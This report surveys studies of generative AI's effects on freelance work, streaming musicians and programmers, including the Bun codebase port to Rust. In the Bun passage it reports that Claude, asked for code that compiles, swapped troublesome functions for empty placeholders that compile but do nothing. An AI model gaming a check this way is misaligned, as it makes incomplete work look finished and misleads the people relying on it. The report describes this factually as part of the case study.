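OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had come out earlier that year. Few freelancers or clients could have prepared for the releases, so researchers treat them as a natural experiment. They compare work that the tools could do with work that the tools could barely help with, before and after the releases. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affects both kinds of work equally, such as a general slump in hiring, but it assumes that both would have followed the same trend without AI.

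Demirci and colleagues studied about 1.2 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared writing, software and engineering jobs with data entry, audio and video jobs, which they considered harder to automate. By a rough calculation from their published averages, writing posts fell to 61% of their earlier level after ChatGPT's release, while posts in the comparison group fell to 88%. Writing posts therefore fell by about 30% relative to the comparison group (61/88 is about 70%).

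Job posts for writing, software and engineering together fell by 21% in relative terms within eight months. Posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% after the image generators arrived. Demand fell more for work that people often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT", which makes an unrelated cause less likely. *Who Is AI Replacing?* also reports, in its published version, that the shortage of posts increased competition among freelancers.

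In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed roughly 80,000 freelancers on Upwork. After ChatGPT was released, writers, editors and proofreaders had 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than they would have if they had kept pace with freelancers less exposed to AI. Designers and artists had almost exactly the same percentage losses after the image generators came out.

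The 2% loss, far smaller than Demirci's 30%, probably understates the damage. Most freelancers start no new job in most months, and the researchers used a mathematical scale that allows for zeros but doesn't give true percentages. They also found that a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and that those who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these figures imply roughly 14% fewer jobs. The average freelancer in the writing study earned only about $181 a month on the platform, so the sums involved were small either way.

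Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) did the most detailed of these early studies, *Winners and losers of generative AI*. They sorted more than three million posts into 116 groups of skills and, with help from an AI model, judged whether a non-expert using ChatGPT could do each kind of work about as well as a freelancer. Twelve groups met this test, mainly in writing and translation. Posts in those twelve groups fell by 7%. They fell by 25% relative to the groups that ChatGPT could barely help with, in large part because demand in the latter groups was growing.

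Posts for some kinds of writing fell far more than the average. Relative to the unaffected groups, posts for "About Us" pages fell by 59% and property descriptions by 52%, while translation in Western European languages fell by 23%. Posts for work lasting up to three weeks fell by about 25%, but those for contracts of 18 to 52 weeks fell by only about 6%, and that smaller fall could be due to chance. A client who hires a writer for a year may be paying for knowledge of the business and someone to hold responsible, as well as for text.

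These estimates may be too low for writers. Teutloff and colleagues counted illustration and graphic design as unaffected because the first version of ChatGPT could not produce images. But other AI tools could, so part of the comparison group was also losing work.

### Whether being good was enough

Skilled freelancers were not protected from the losses, as they might have been if clients had used AI only for mediocre work. Hui and colleagues tested six measures, none of which offered protection: past jobs, past earnings, the skill level of those jobs, Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, hourly rate and the share of jobs completed successfully.

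The evidence is less clear on whether the best freelancers did worse than everyone else. Writers and editors with the badge lost more work and income than those without it, but among designers the badge made no significant difference. The number of past jobs made no significant difference in either group, while freelancers with higher success rates lost more in both. The researchers call this evidence "suggestive". They recorded the badges, hourly rates and success rates after ChatGPT's release, so AI could already have influenced these measures. Some of the pattern may also arise because freelancers who seldom found work had little work to lose.

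Later accounts dropped much of this caution. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, by the same researchers, states without qualification that highly skilled freelancers suffered more. The paper's table implies that jobs fell by an extra 0.5% for each near-tripling of past earnings. The paper's text mistakenly gives that drop for each 1% of extra earnings, and INFORMS's press release, *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, repeats the error. At that rate, a writer who had earned 20% more than a colleague would have lost an extra 10% of her jobs, several times the study's average loss.

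Experience did not protect freelancers from the fall in job posts. In the writing and translation groups that Teutloff and colleagues studied, posts fell by about 17% when clients wanted a cheap novice, 24% when they wanted someone at an intermediate level, and 26% when they were willing to pay more for a veteran. These differences are too small to show that veterans did worse than novices.

More recent data point the same way. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They built a model that uses a freelancer's self-description, education and work history, platform reputation, and price to predict how many contracts she wins. They then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the predictions, and whether this changed after ChatGPT's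 release.

In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, factors other than price became 7.8% less important to clients, compared with work that AI could not do, while price became 1.1% more important. Freelancers with strong records lost some of their advantage, and clients shifted towards cheaper freelancers. These effects were still growing in the last part of the period studied.

This is the most direct evidence that freelance work is becoming more interchangeable, though a change of 7.8% means clients still care a lot about whom they hire. The study has to rely mostly on profiles as they stood in March 2026, and it misses anyone who had closed their account by then, which may make the market look healthier than it is.

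### Translators as correctors

Translators faced machine competition well before ChatGPT. Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their main comparison because tools such as Google Translate had already changed demand for it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study of freelancers between May 2022 and October 2023, in which translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT's release. Web developers, who also sell work to a specification, completed more tasks and earned more.

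Many translators now do post-editing, which means correcting a machine's translation. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that clients pay less for post-editing than for a fresh translation, even though it can take more care. Bad machine translations used to be easy to spot, but a modern one may read smoothly and still be wrong, so the translator has to compare it closely with the original.

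Suppose a translator charges 10 cents a word and translates 400 words an hour, so she earns $40 an hour. A client then offers her 6 cents a word for post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation. To earn the same hourly rate, she has to correct about 667 words an hour. If hidden errors slow her down to 550, she earns $33 an hour. Even if she reaches 667, she gets 150 hours of work and $6,000 from a 100,000-word job, instead of 250 hours and $10,000.

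The screenwriters' contract prevents studios from similarly supplying an AI draft and paying the writer only to rewrite it. Translators' professional associations publish guidance on rates, but clients aren't obliged to pay those rates. Freelance copywriters and programmers on platforms don't have even this guidance.

Rajpal also expects post-editing to weaken the skills it depends on. Freelancers learn mostly through paid work, so a writer who spends her days editing machine drafts gets less practice at writing. As the models improve, clients may need fewer editors, and she will be less prepared for other work. This prediction comes from a position paper that draws partly on unfinished interviews and gives no figures for rates or earnings. The early fall in translators' earnings is better established than the size of the discount for post-editing.

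### What clients order now

In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), which compares what people do with ChatGPT to what they hire freelancers for. The researchers sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's job categories. The last column of the table, calculated from the published shares, shows how much each category's share of Upwork posts changed in a year.

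| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in Upwork share since first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.3% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 10.2% | 0.4% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 5.9% | 1.1% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 2.3% | 10.5% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 10.0% | +16% |

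The share of all posts that were for content writing, such as blogs and articles, was still falling more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Illustration's share also fell, but more slowly, and the share for graphic design, a much larger category, barely changed. A category's share can fall while its number of posts grows, but Chin and colleagues report that the number of content writing posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025.

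The report also covers 63 categories from early 2023 to late 2025. If clients replace freelancers with ChatGPT, categories that are common in ChatGPT use should lose share on Upwork, and uncommon ones should gain it. Forty-three categories fit this pattern. Of the other 20, six were common in ChatGPT use but gained share, and 14 were uncommon but lost share. If ChatGPT use had nothing to do with demand for freelancers, about half, or 32, might have fit the pattern by chance. Substitution therefore looks real, but it explains only part of what happened.

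Video editors and animators usually work as anonymously as copywriters, but demand for their work rose. Chin and colleagues suggest that clients still need freelancers for work that involves specialised tools and a finished product. If so, video editors benefited because AI could not yet do that work, and clients need not have cared whether a person made the video. This advantage will shrink as AI video tools improve. Two legal categories also gained share, perhaps partly because of licensing, though the report doesn't test this.

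OpenAI sells ChatGPT, and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers, so both companies have an interest in finding that AI and freelancers work well together. All six authors work for one of the two companies. They say that their comparisons are descriptive and do not show that ChatGPT caused the changes in demand.

### Bigger projects at the same hourly rate

The finding that sounds best for freelancers is that fixed budgets are about 52% higher for "AI-related" posts, which ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving AI output, than for other posts in the same category and month. But hourly rates are only about 1.5% higher. Freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related work also worked about 41% more hours during the first 90 days.

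Suppose an ordinary contract pays $20 an hour for 50 hours, or $1,000. With these differences, an AI-related contract would pay $20.30 an hour for 70.5 hours, or about $1,431. Nearly all of the extra money comes from the extra hours. The larger fixed budgets probably reflect bigger projects too, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. A freelancer who is short of work would still welcome a bigger project, but there is little sign here that clients pay more per hour for AI skills.

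The category is also broad, covering both engineers who build chatbots and writers who edit machine prose. AI-generated written content became a smaller part of it between 2023 and 2025. Adding "AI" to a profile doesn't qualify a copywriter for the engineering jobs. Teutloff and colleagues found a similar divide in the earlier data, with demand for AI chatbot developers nearly tripling while demand for most kinds of commercial writing fell.

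### Moving to other work

Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2026), in *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, used an online platform's internal data to follow freelancers who were already working there when ChatGPT came out. Those whose work was more exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts. Highly skilled freelancers were less likely to do either, and also less likely to cut back on using the platform. The researchers attribute this to how much they would lose by changing course. A translator who has spent twenty years on German patents, for example, would have to give up most of the expertise that makes her valuable.

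Freelancers who move to a new kind of work also have to compete with others who make the same move. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, cites an earlier finding that many text freelancers began to bid for programming jobs after ChatGPT made coding easier. Teutloff and colleagues summarise research which found that when image generators arrived, the weaker designers on one crowdsourcing platform left and the more capable ones moved to complex tasks.

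Interviews from Bangladesh show how freelancers can adapt to AI and still fail to protect their prices. Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 online freelancers in mid-2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. Twenty-one used generative AI for their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Eleven of the 16 thought AI mainly threatened somebody else, such as beginners, people doing basic tasks or workers in another field.

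Hasan calls their situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the work looks easier and its price falls. One freelancer said his community had an informal rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now do it for $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then design templates and AI. Another said that clients who offered her less would explain, "I can do this with AI, too." If she believes that such a client is willing to try, she has a reason to lower her price, even though he might be bluffing or might produce something much worse than she would.

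The interviewees were a small group, mostly students recruited through personal contacts and Facebook, so the interviews can show how prices could fall but not how often they did. Only three interviewees directly described pressure on prices, and none said that using AI had lowered their own.

Latif surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them. They described growing competition and big changes in how they worked, though those who had learned to use AI well were less worried about losing their jobs. Latif also modelled four kinds of work, including writing and transcription. In the model, AI heavily disrupts all four but harms livelihoods less, partly because it speeds up the many unpaid tasks that freelancers do. The time saved helps only if freelancers can fill it with paid work, which is harder when more people bid for fewer jobs.

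### Advertising human-only work

None of these studies compares freelancers who promise to work without AI with similar freelancers who advertise AI skills. Chin and colleagues looked at what clients asked for, not what freelancers promised. Siddiq and Zhang had the text of nearly 50,000 profiles but did not report results for those that rule out AI. So there is no direct evidence on whether a human-only promise brings in more work or higher pay on these platforms.

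The indirect evidence favours AI skills, but it mostly concerns people other than freelance writers, translators and illustrators. Teutloff and colleagues cite research showing that workers with AI and machine-learning skills earn more than similarly skilled workers without them. They also cite *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), which found that freelancers who integrated generative AI into their work attracted more jobs. Those freelancers may already have been more energetic or more skilled. Higher pay for people who can build AI systems also doesn't predict what happens when an illustrator admits to using an image generator, since the experiments on disclosure found that people mark down such work.

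A human-only promise might appeal to clients who are tired of machine prose. Freelancers told Rajpal that clients learn to recognise AI writing and complain about it. But those clients then hired freelancers to correct the AI's text, and paid less than they once had for original work. They wanted text that didn't sound like a machine, which a better model might also give them. A human-only promise is worth more to a client whose own customers care who did the work, such as a publisher commissioning a book cover, than to a shop that needs 200 product descriptions quickly.

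## Recording musicians on streaming services

Unlike most product descriptions, a song on a streaming service carries its artist's name, so listeners have some reason to care who made it. But listeners usually pay for a single subscription, so they don't choose between a human song at one price and a machine-made song at another. How much musicians gain by insisting on human music therefore depends on how the service divides the subscription money and which songs it recommends.

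### How streaming pays

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay "pro rata", according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). The service puts part of its revenue into a royalty pool. An artist whose catalogue gets 1% of all plays earns 1% of the pool, before any record label takes its share:

royalty = pool × (artist's plays ÷ all plays)

Suppose a service has $1 million to pay out for a month with 250 million plays, or 0.4 cents per play. A musician with 500,000 plays gets $2,000. Then someone generates 10,000 songs with AI and programs bots (automated accounts) to play each one 500 times. This adds 5 million plays, but the pool stays at $1 million. The musician's royalty drops to $1,961, and the fraudster collects about $19,600. Spreading the plays over thousands of songs helps the fraudster, because 500 plays of one song attract much less attention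 than 5 million.

If real listeners play AI songs a million times instead of human ones, the total stays at 250 million plays and each play still earns 0.4 cents. Human musicians together lose $4,000, or 0.4% of their royalties. A pianist who records music for falling asleep could lose a much larger share, while a famous singer could lose nothing. AI songs that nobody plays don't reduce anyone's royalties, however many there are.

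The service pays out $1 million in every version of this example, so it has less reason than musicians to care who gets the money. Its rules on AI are therefore likely to depend on what subscribers and record labels will tolerate.

### Half the uploads, few of the plays

Deezer, a French streaming service, has used software to detect AI-generated tracks since early 2025. The table compares the figures it published in November 2025 (Deezer, 2025) with those in a company statement from eleven months later, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

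| Fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New tracks per day | Over 50,000 | Nearly 90,000 |
| Share of all new tracks | 34% | Over 50% on peak days |
| Share of plays | About 0.5% | 1–3% |
| Share of those plays that were fraudulent | Up to 70% | Up to 85% (in 2025) |

If 85% of the AI plays are fake, real plays of AI tracks make up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays on Deezer. The true share could be higher, because 85% is the highest fraud rate Deezer found and it comes from the previous year.

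Deezer has labelled fully AI-generated music since June 2025 but keeps it available for people who want it (Deezer, 2026). It leaves these tracks out of automated recommendations and its editors' playlists, and had excluded more than 42 million of them by August 2026. Before the end of 2026, it plans to add a switch that lets subscribers hide AI tracks, albums and artists from their search results. Deezer excludes fraudulent plays from royalty payments but still pays royalties for genuine plays of AI tracks. It says that ending those payments would need careful consideration.

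Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits when the music industry worries about AI. But Apple has reported much the same gap. According to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*, Apple Music executive Oliver Schusser said in April 2026 that AI had generated more than a third of the tracks the service received, but those tracks got less than 0.5% of listening.

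### Why so few people listen

These figures might mean that people prefer human music, but Deezer's rule against recommending AI songs would also keep listening low. A new song by an unknown human band would struggle under the same rule. Many of the AI tracks may not have been meant for human listeners, since Deezer believes that most uploaders are trying to collect royalties through fraud.

Comparing AI's share of uploads with its share of plays also exaggerates the gap, because the uploads are all new and people still listen to decades of older music. Suppose songs from the past two years get 10% of all plays, and AI generated 40% of those songs. If listeners liked the AI songs as much as the new human ones, AI would still get only 4% of plays. A fair comparison would be between AI songs and human songs that are equally new and obscure.

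AI labels can't explain the low figure at Apple. Apple Music announced its "Made With AI" label for listeners in August 2026 (Barmack, 2026, *Apple Music's Big AI Test*), four months after Schusser described how little people played AI songs.

Many people have AI songs in their playlists and probably don't know it. Wendel (2026), *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, a Deezer press release, reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists* had reported 43% a few months earlier. Yet 74% of streaming users in the survey thought they had none. The survey covered different people from those who switched to Deezer, and a single track was enough to count, but the figures suggest that many listeners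 don't mind how AI music sounds.

Streaming recommendations can bring AI music to listeners. Spotify's personalised playlist, Discover Weekly, included songs by the AI band The Velvet Sundown, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025). *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) reports that the band first appeared in June 2025 and had more than 850,000 monthly listeners on Spotify. In July its self-described creator admitted that it was entirely AI-generated.

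Deezer's new switch for filtering out fully AI-generated music could provide better evidence of what listeners want than surveys do. In the 2025 survey, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out such music, and 41% said so in 2026. If Deezer publishes the share of subscribers who turn the filter on, musicians will know how many act on that preference. Deezer could also recommend AI songs to a random group of subscribers, label the songs for half the group, and compare how often each half skips them.

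### Can listeners hear the difference?

The best-known listening test was part of a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for Deezer in October 2025. The survey covered 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in eight countries, including the United States, Brazil and Japan. Each participant heard three tracks and judged whether AI had generated them. All three were rock, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Two were AI-generated, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Deezer reported that 97% of participants failed.

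Only 3% of listeners passed. If passing meant judging all three tracks correctly, 12.5% would have passed by tossing a coin for each track. Perhaps people assume that a person made a song unless something sounds wrong. If everyone called each track human 80% of the time, whether or not a person made it, about 3% would pass (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032). The result is therefore consistent with listeners hearing no difference between AI and human tracks.

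Three rock clips can't show how well jazz fans would tell AI jazz from human jazz, or whether people would notice a fake song by their favourite singer. But musicians take a risk when they tell the public that it can hear the difference. In the experiment by Friedrichsen and colleagues, listeners even liked the AI songs better until they learned that AI had made them.

The claim that human origin matters in itself is safer. In the 2026 survey, 54% considered it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% accepted using AI to produce, mix or master one. Most (80%) wanted labels on both AI-generated and AI-assisted music. None of the respondents had to pay for their preference, so the survey has the same weakness as the polls on human-made art. Attitudes also vary by country. In Brazil, 61% thought AI could be a valuable tool for making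 music, compared with 37% in the US, where the share had fallen 17 percentage points in a year.

If listeners care whether a person or AI made a recording but can't hear the difference, someone has to tell them. That job falls mostly to the streaming companies.

### What the services allow

Bandcamp, an online record store that emphasises fans' direct support for artists, itself insists on a human element. It announced in January 2026 that "music is much more than a product to be consumed", as quoted in MusicRadar's *Musicians are more than mere producers of sound*. It banned music generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI and the use of AI to impersonate other artists or styles, according to CMS's *AI-Generated Music* (2026). The ban probably costs Bandcamp little, because its customers want to support musicians.

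Tidal, a subscription service, tried milder measures first. It labelled wholly AI-generated tracks and stopped paying royalties on them from 15 July 2026, according to 404 Media's *Tidal says it won't pay royalties for AI generated music* (2026). On 24 November, Tidal said that such tracks still made up 43% of those it had received in the previous 90 days, with a peak above 60% on 6 November, according to Giella's *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (2026). Uploads may have continued because distributors send the same track to many services at once, so an uploader has little reason to leave out one that doesn't pay.

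Tidal then announced that it would ban such tracks starting 9 December. Bonifacic (2026), in *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely*, reports that the company expects to remove 29 million tracks, while Resnikoff (2026), in *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*, puts the number at roughly 27 million.

Spotify, which has 777 million monthly users, has not followed Tidal. *Spotify Gives Artists More Control Over AI Impersonation* (White, 2026) compared the two companies' policies the day after Tidal's announcement. Spotify mainly tells listeners who an artist is. In spring 2026 it introduced a green "Verified by Spotify" badge, which is unavailable to profiles that mainly represent AI-generated music or AI personas, according to The Star's *Spotify rolls out badge to distinguish human artists from AI* (2026). In September it began putting an "AI Persona" badge on profiles whose artist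 appears not to be a real person, and by default it doesn't recommend music from those profiles.

| Service | Fully AI-generated tracks | Partly AI-generated tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Bandcamp | Banned | Banned if AI made a substantial part |
| Tidal | Banned from 9 December 2026 | Allowed |
| Deezer | Allowed with a label, but not recommended | Allowed |
| Apple Music | Allowed with a label | Allowed, with a label if AI made a material part |
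| Spotify | Allowed, but AI personas get a badge and are not recommended by default | Allowed, and artists may disclose AI use in the credits |

Spotify says the AI Persona badge concerns the artist's public identity, not how the music was made. A man who generates all his songs with AI but uses his own name and photograph would therefore not receive the badge, though he might not qualify for verification either. A poet who writes her own lyrics but presents a photorealistic AI singer as the artist would probably receive it.

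Streaming services also fail to label some popular AI songs. In December 2026 someone leaked a major record company's report on unlabelled AI music. *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, 2026) names Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue as well-known AI artists without AI labels on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube. Some unlabelled tracks had millions of plays, according to *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026). If the services' software also failed to detect such songs, the official figures understate how much AI music people hear.

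Musicians have less control over these rules than screenwriters have over theirs. The studios can't change the writers' contract on their own before 2030, but Spotify can start recommending AI personas whenever it likes. The company says its approach will evolve.

### An AI singer with a record deal

Xania Monet is an AI-generated R&B singer who reached the Billboard charts in 2025. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and uses the AI song generator Suno to turn them into songs. The record company Hallwood Media signed Monet to a multimillion-dollar deal that autumn, Michigan Public reported, citing Billboard.

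Jones did not hide her use of AI, so disclosure doesn't always ruin a musician's prospects. But Monet is one success, while there are tens of millions of AI tracks, and a person with a story is behind the character. Jones also wrote the words herself, which gives her a stronger claim to copyright than someone who only typed a prompt. Fans may have valued her part in the songs. If so, a little human involvement can earn much of the goodwill that musicians hope to keep for fully human work.

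Monet's success worries other singers for a different reason, which is that the songs needed no singer or band. Suno supplied the voice and the instruments. In the 2026 Deezer survey, 60% thought fully AI-generated tracks should stay out of the major charts. Such a rule would deny AI acts some publicity but would not stop anyone from listening.

### Protests, licences and AI credits

In February 2026 artists' rights groups published an open letter called "Say No To Suno". They complained that AI songs dilute the royalty pool. They also made a separate complaint about ownership, that the generators derive those songs from musicians' own work. The singer SZA told the magazine i-D that she felt "at war" with AI. She objected to its stereotyped imitations of Black music and to AI covers of Olivia Dean, who can't collect the royalties from them.

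Public opinion has moved toward the protesters' view. Luminate, a company that studies the entertainment business, found that net interest in AI music among American consumers fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November. A negative score means more people feel uncomfortable with AI in music than comfortable. About a third were indifferent. Audrey Schomer, who wrote the report, suggests that musicians who speak out may have contributed to the fall, but Luminate didn't ask people why they had changed their minds. As with the campaign against "canned music", people could disapprove without giving anything up.

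Record labels have been more willing to make deals. Suno and its rival Udio have faced lawsuits for training on music without permission, yet by spring 2026 several labels and publishers, including Universal and Warner, had signed licensing agreements with AI song generators. The agreements would pay artists and songwriters who choose to let the generators use their voice, likeness or style. By December, as the leaked report shows, at least one major label was also tracking unlabelled AI songs on streaming services. Labels own recordings, so they can earn money from AI companies that pay for them and lose money when other AI companies use them without paying.

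These deals will probably help famous singers most, because fans would pay to hear their voices in new songs. A studio drummer whose playing the public wouldn't recognise has much less to license. Demand may also be lower than the labels hope. People in Luminate's survey were most negative about AI songs in the style of an existing artist, and services such as Spotify have said they would like to let fans remix existing songs with AI.

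Other musicians use AI tools openly. Spotify says artists submit tens of thousands of AI credits a day to tell listeners how they used AI in a song. This disclosure is voluntary, so the number doesn't show how many others use AI without disclosing it.

### Who stands to lose income

The most widely quoted figure on musicians' losses is a forecast that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, could be at risk by 2028. CISAC, an international body for the societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators, commissioned it from the consultancy PMP Strategy, and Deezer took part. Collecting societies want AI companies to pay their members, so they have an interest in a large number, and revenue at risk has not yet been lost. For streaming royalties to fall by a quarter simply because listeners switched to AI songs, those songs would need a quarter of all genuine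 plays, and on Deezer in 2026 they probably had less than half of one percent.

But plays measure competition between finished recordings, and many musicians earn their living in other ways. So that small share doesn't show that musicians as a whole have lost less than half a percent of their income.

Live performers are the least exposed, because a song generator can't play at a wedding. Their advantage comes from the kind of work they do, as it did for the theatre musicians who accompanied stage shows after sound film arrived. Live performers could still lose indirectly if AI songs fill the playlists where new fans might have found them.

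Established recording artists also have some protection, since fans look for them by name. Spotify says it has verified as human more than 99% of the artists that listeners actively search for. Apple Music reported on an older page that the number of recording artists whose catalogues earned over $50,000 a year had more than doubled since 2017. That figure counts only successful artists, so it doesn't show what happened to a typical musician. For well-known artists, impersonation may be a bigger threat than competition. Tidal has removed over 65,000 tracks it suspected of misusing artists' names, and Spotify now lets artists approve releases before they appear on their profiles.

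Session musicians, who play on other people's recordings for a fee, could lose work without any change in the streaming figures. Suppose a singer who used to pay four players $300 each to record a song now sings over an AI-generated backing track. The song still counts as human-made or AI-assisted. She earns the same royalties and saves $1,200, but the players earn nothing. Tidal's ban wouldn't affect this song because AI didn't generate all of it. Bandcamp's stricter rule might, if the backing counts as a substantial part of the music.

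Composers of background and library music, which businesses license for adverts, videos and shops, are in much the same position as freelance copywriters. A café owner seldom cares who composed the music she plays. If she generates it herself with AI, the composer loses a fee, but the loss doesn't appear in Deezer's or Apple's data because nobody streamed a song. Demirci and colleagues' assumption that audio work was hard to automate no longer holds for music that a client can generate by typing a sentence into Suno. Labels and badges on streaming services offer these composers almost no protection, because their customers don't choose music by artist.

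## Programmers and code written by AI

Few app users ask who wrote the code, just as few café owners ask who composed their background music. Programmers have mostly accepted this. They have rarely claimed that code needs a human author, and they adopted AI tools early.

### What programmers think of AI

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, surveys them every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. In 2025, 40% of American workers said they used AI on the job, about half the share among developers.

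Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey drew 30,903 responses. Of those who use AI coding assistants or agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps with little supervision), 73% use them daily, according to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). About a third of daily AI users spend at least four hours a day with the tools. Daily use of agents at work rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026).

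In another survey, 7,258 web developers estimated that AI generated 56% of their code in 2026, up from 28% a year earlier (Askayo, 2026, *The Hype Meets the Data*). These figures are probably too high for programmers in general. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* warns that developers who already use AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it. Stack Overflow's respondents also chose to take part, and in 2026 the site changed its question about AI use, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains.

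In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 62% of respondents had a favourable view of using AI at work and about 22% had an unfavourable one. The survey also found that 33% were unhappy at work and 22% were happy, but it doesn't show whether AI was the reason.

Some programmers do describe a loss. In a 2023 New Yorker essay on the "waning days of the craft", the programmer James Somers wrote that he felt like composing a eulogy for coding. This loss is about the experience of writing code, so a programmer can feel it and still agree that customers will be just as happy with code written by AI.

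A few open-source projects, whose volunteers publish their code for anyone to use, have refused AI contributions. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned them in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. A month later NetBSD, another operating system, decided to presume that AI-generated code was "tainted" unless its core team approved it in writing. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, began declining such code in 2025 because the legal status of AI output was unclear and contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their work.

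These bans mostly rest on concerns about copyright, quality and ethics rather than on insistence on a human element. A project that worries about copyright could accept AI code once courts settle the question, and one that worries about quality could do so once the code is good enough. Only Gentoo's ethical objection would clearly remain after both changes, and it is more about how companies build and sell AI than about whether a program needs a human author.

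### Half a million lines in eleven days

The translation of Bun from one programming language to another shows how much of the work AI can now do. Bun runs software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and its command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version largely by hand in the language Zig. In May 2026 he had Anthropic's model Claude translate the whole program into Rust.

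In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that he was tired of bugs in which Bun used memory it had already released, which sometimes made it crash. Bun was written in Zig, where programmers have to release each piece of memory themselves. Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects most code with this mistake. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought translating them by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year. Such estimates tend to be optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old version.

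Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. After a trial on three files, Sumner set Claude to work on all 1,448, with up to about 64 copies running at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the new code and had instructions to assume it was wrong.

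At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of them worked. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which other copies of Claude fixed. Then they worked through Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks on some systems. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, eleven days after he started, once every test passed on all six kinds of computer that Bun supports. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

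Sumner supervised more than he programmed. Early on, several copies of Claude disrupted each other's work, so he forbade the commands that caused this. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some troublesome functions with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He generally corrected the instructions and left the code to Claude, though he also read a lot of the code alongside the original.

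This task suited AI well because the old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and the tests could catch most departures from it. Programmers starting something new rarely have either. The port introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and the team was still preparing the first official release when Sumner wrote about it in July. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral source. He says the team would never have attempted the port without AI, so it did not put three engineers out of work.

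Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on Bun and switched to the Rust version in June. It started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed", which pleased Sumner. A novelist who had replaced half a million lines of her own prose with AI-generated text would be unlikely to advertise it as he did.

### What payroll records show

Surveys of working programmers leave out people who never got a job, so the best evidence on them comes from payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which handles pay for over 26 million workers at American firms. They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data up to June 2026.

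They kept only firms that appeared in every month from January 2021, which left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. The least exposed group includes cleaners, plumbers and construction labourers, and the most exposed includes software developers, accountants and customer service representatives.

The main comparison is between workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI and workers of the same age in less exposed ones. Older workers provide a check, because if a general slump in office work were the cause, experienced accountants and programmers should have suffered too.

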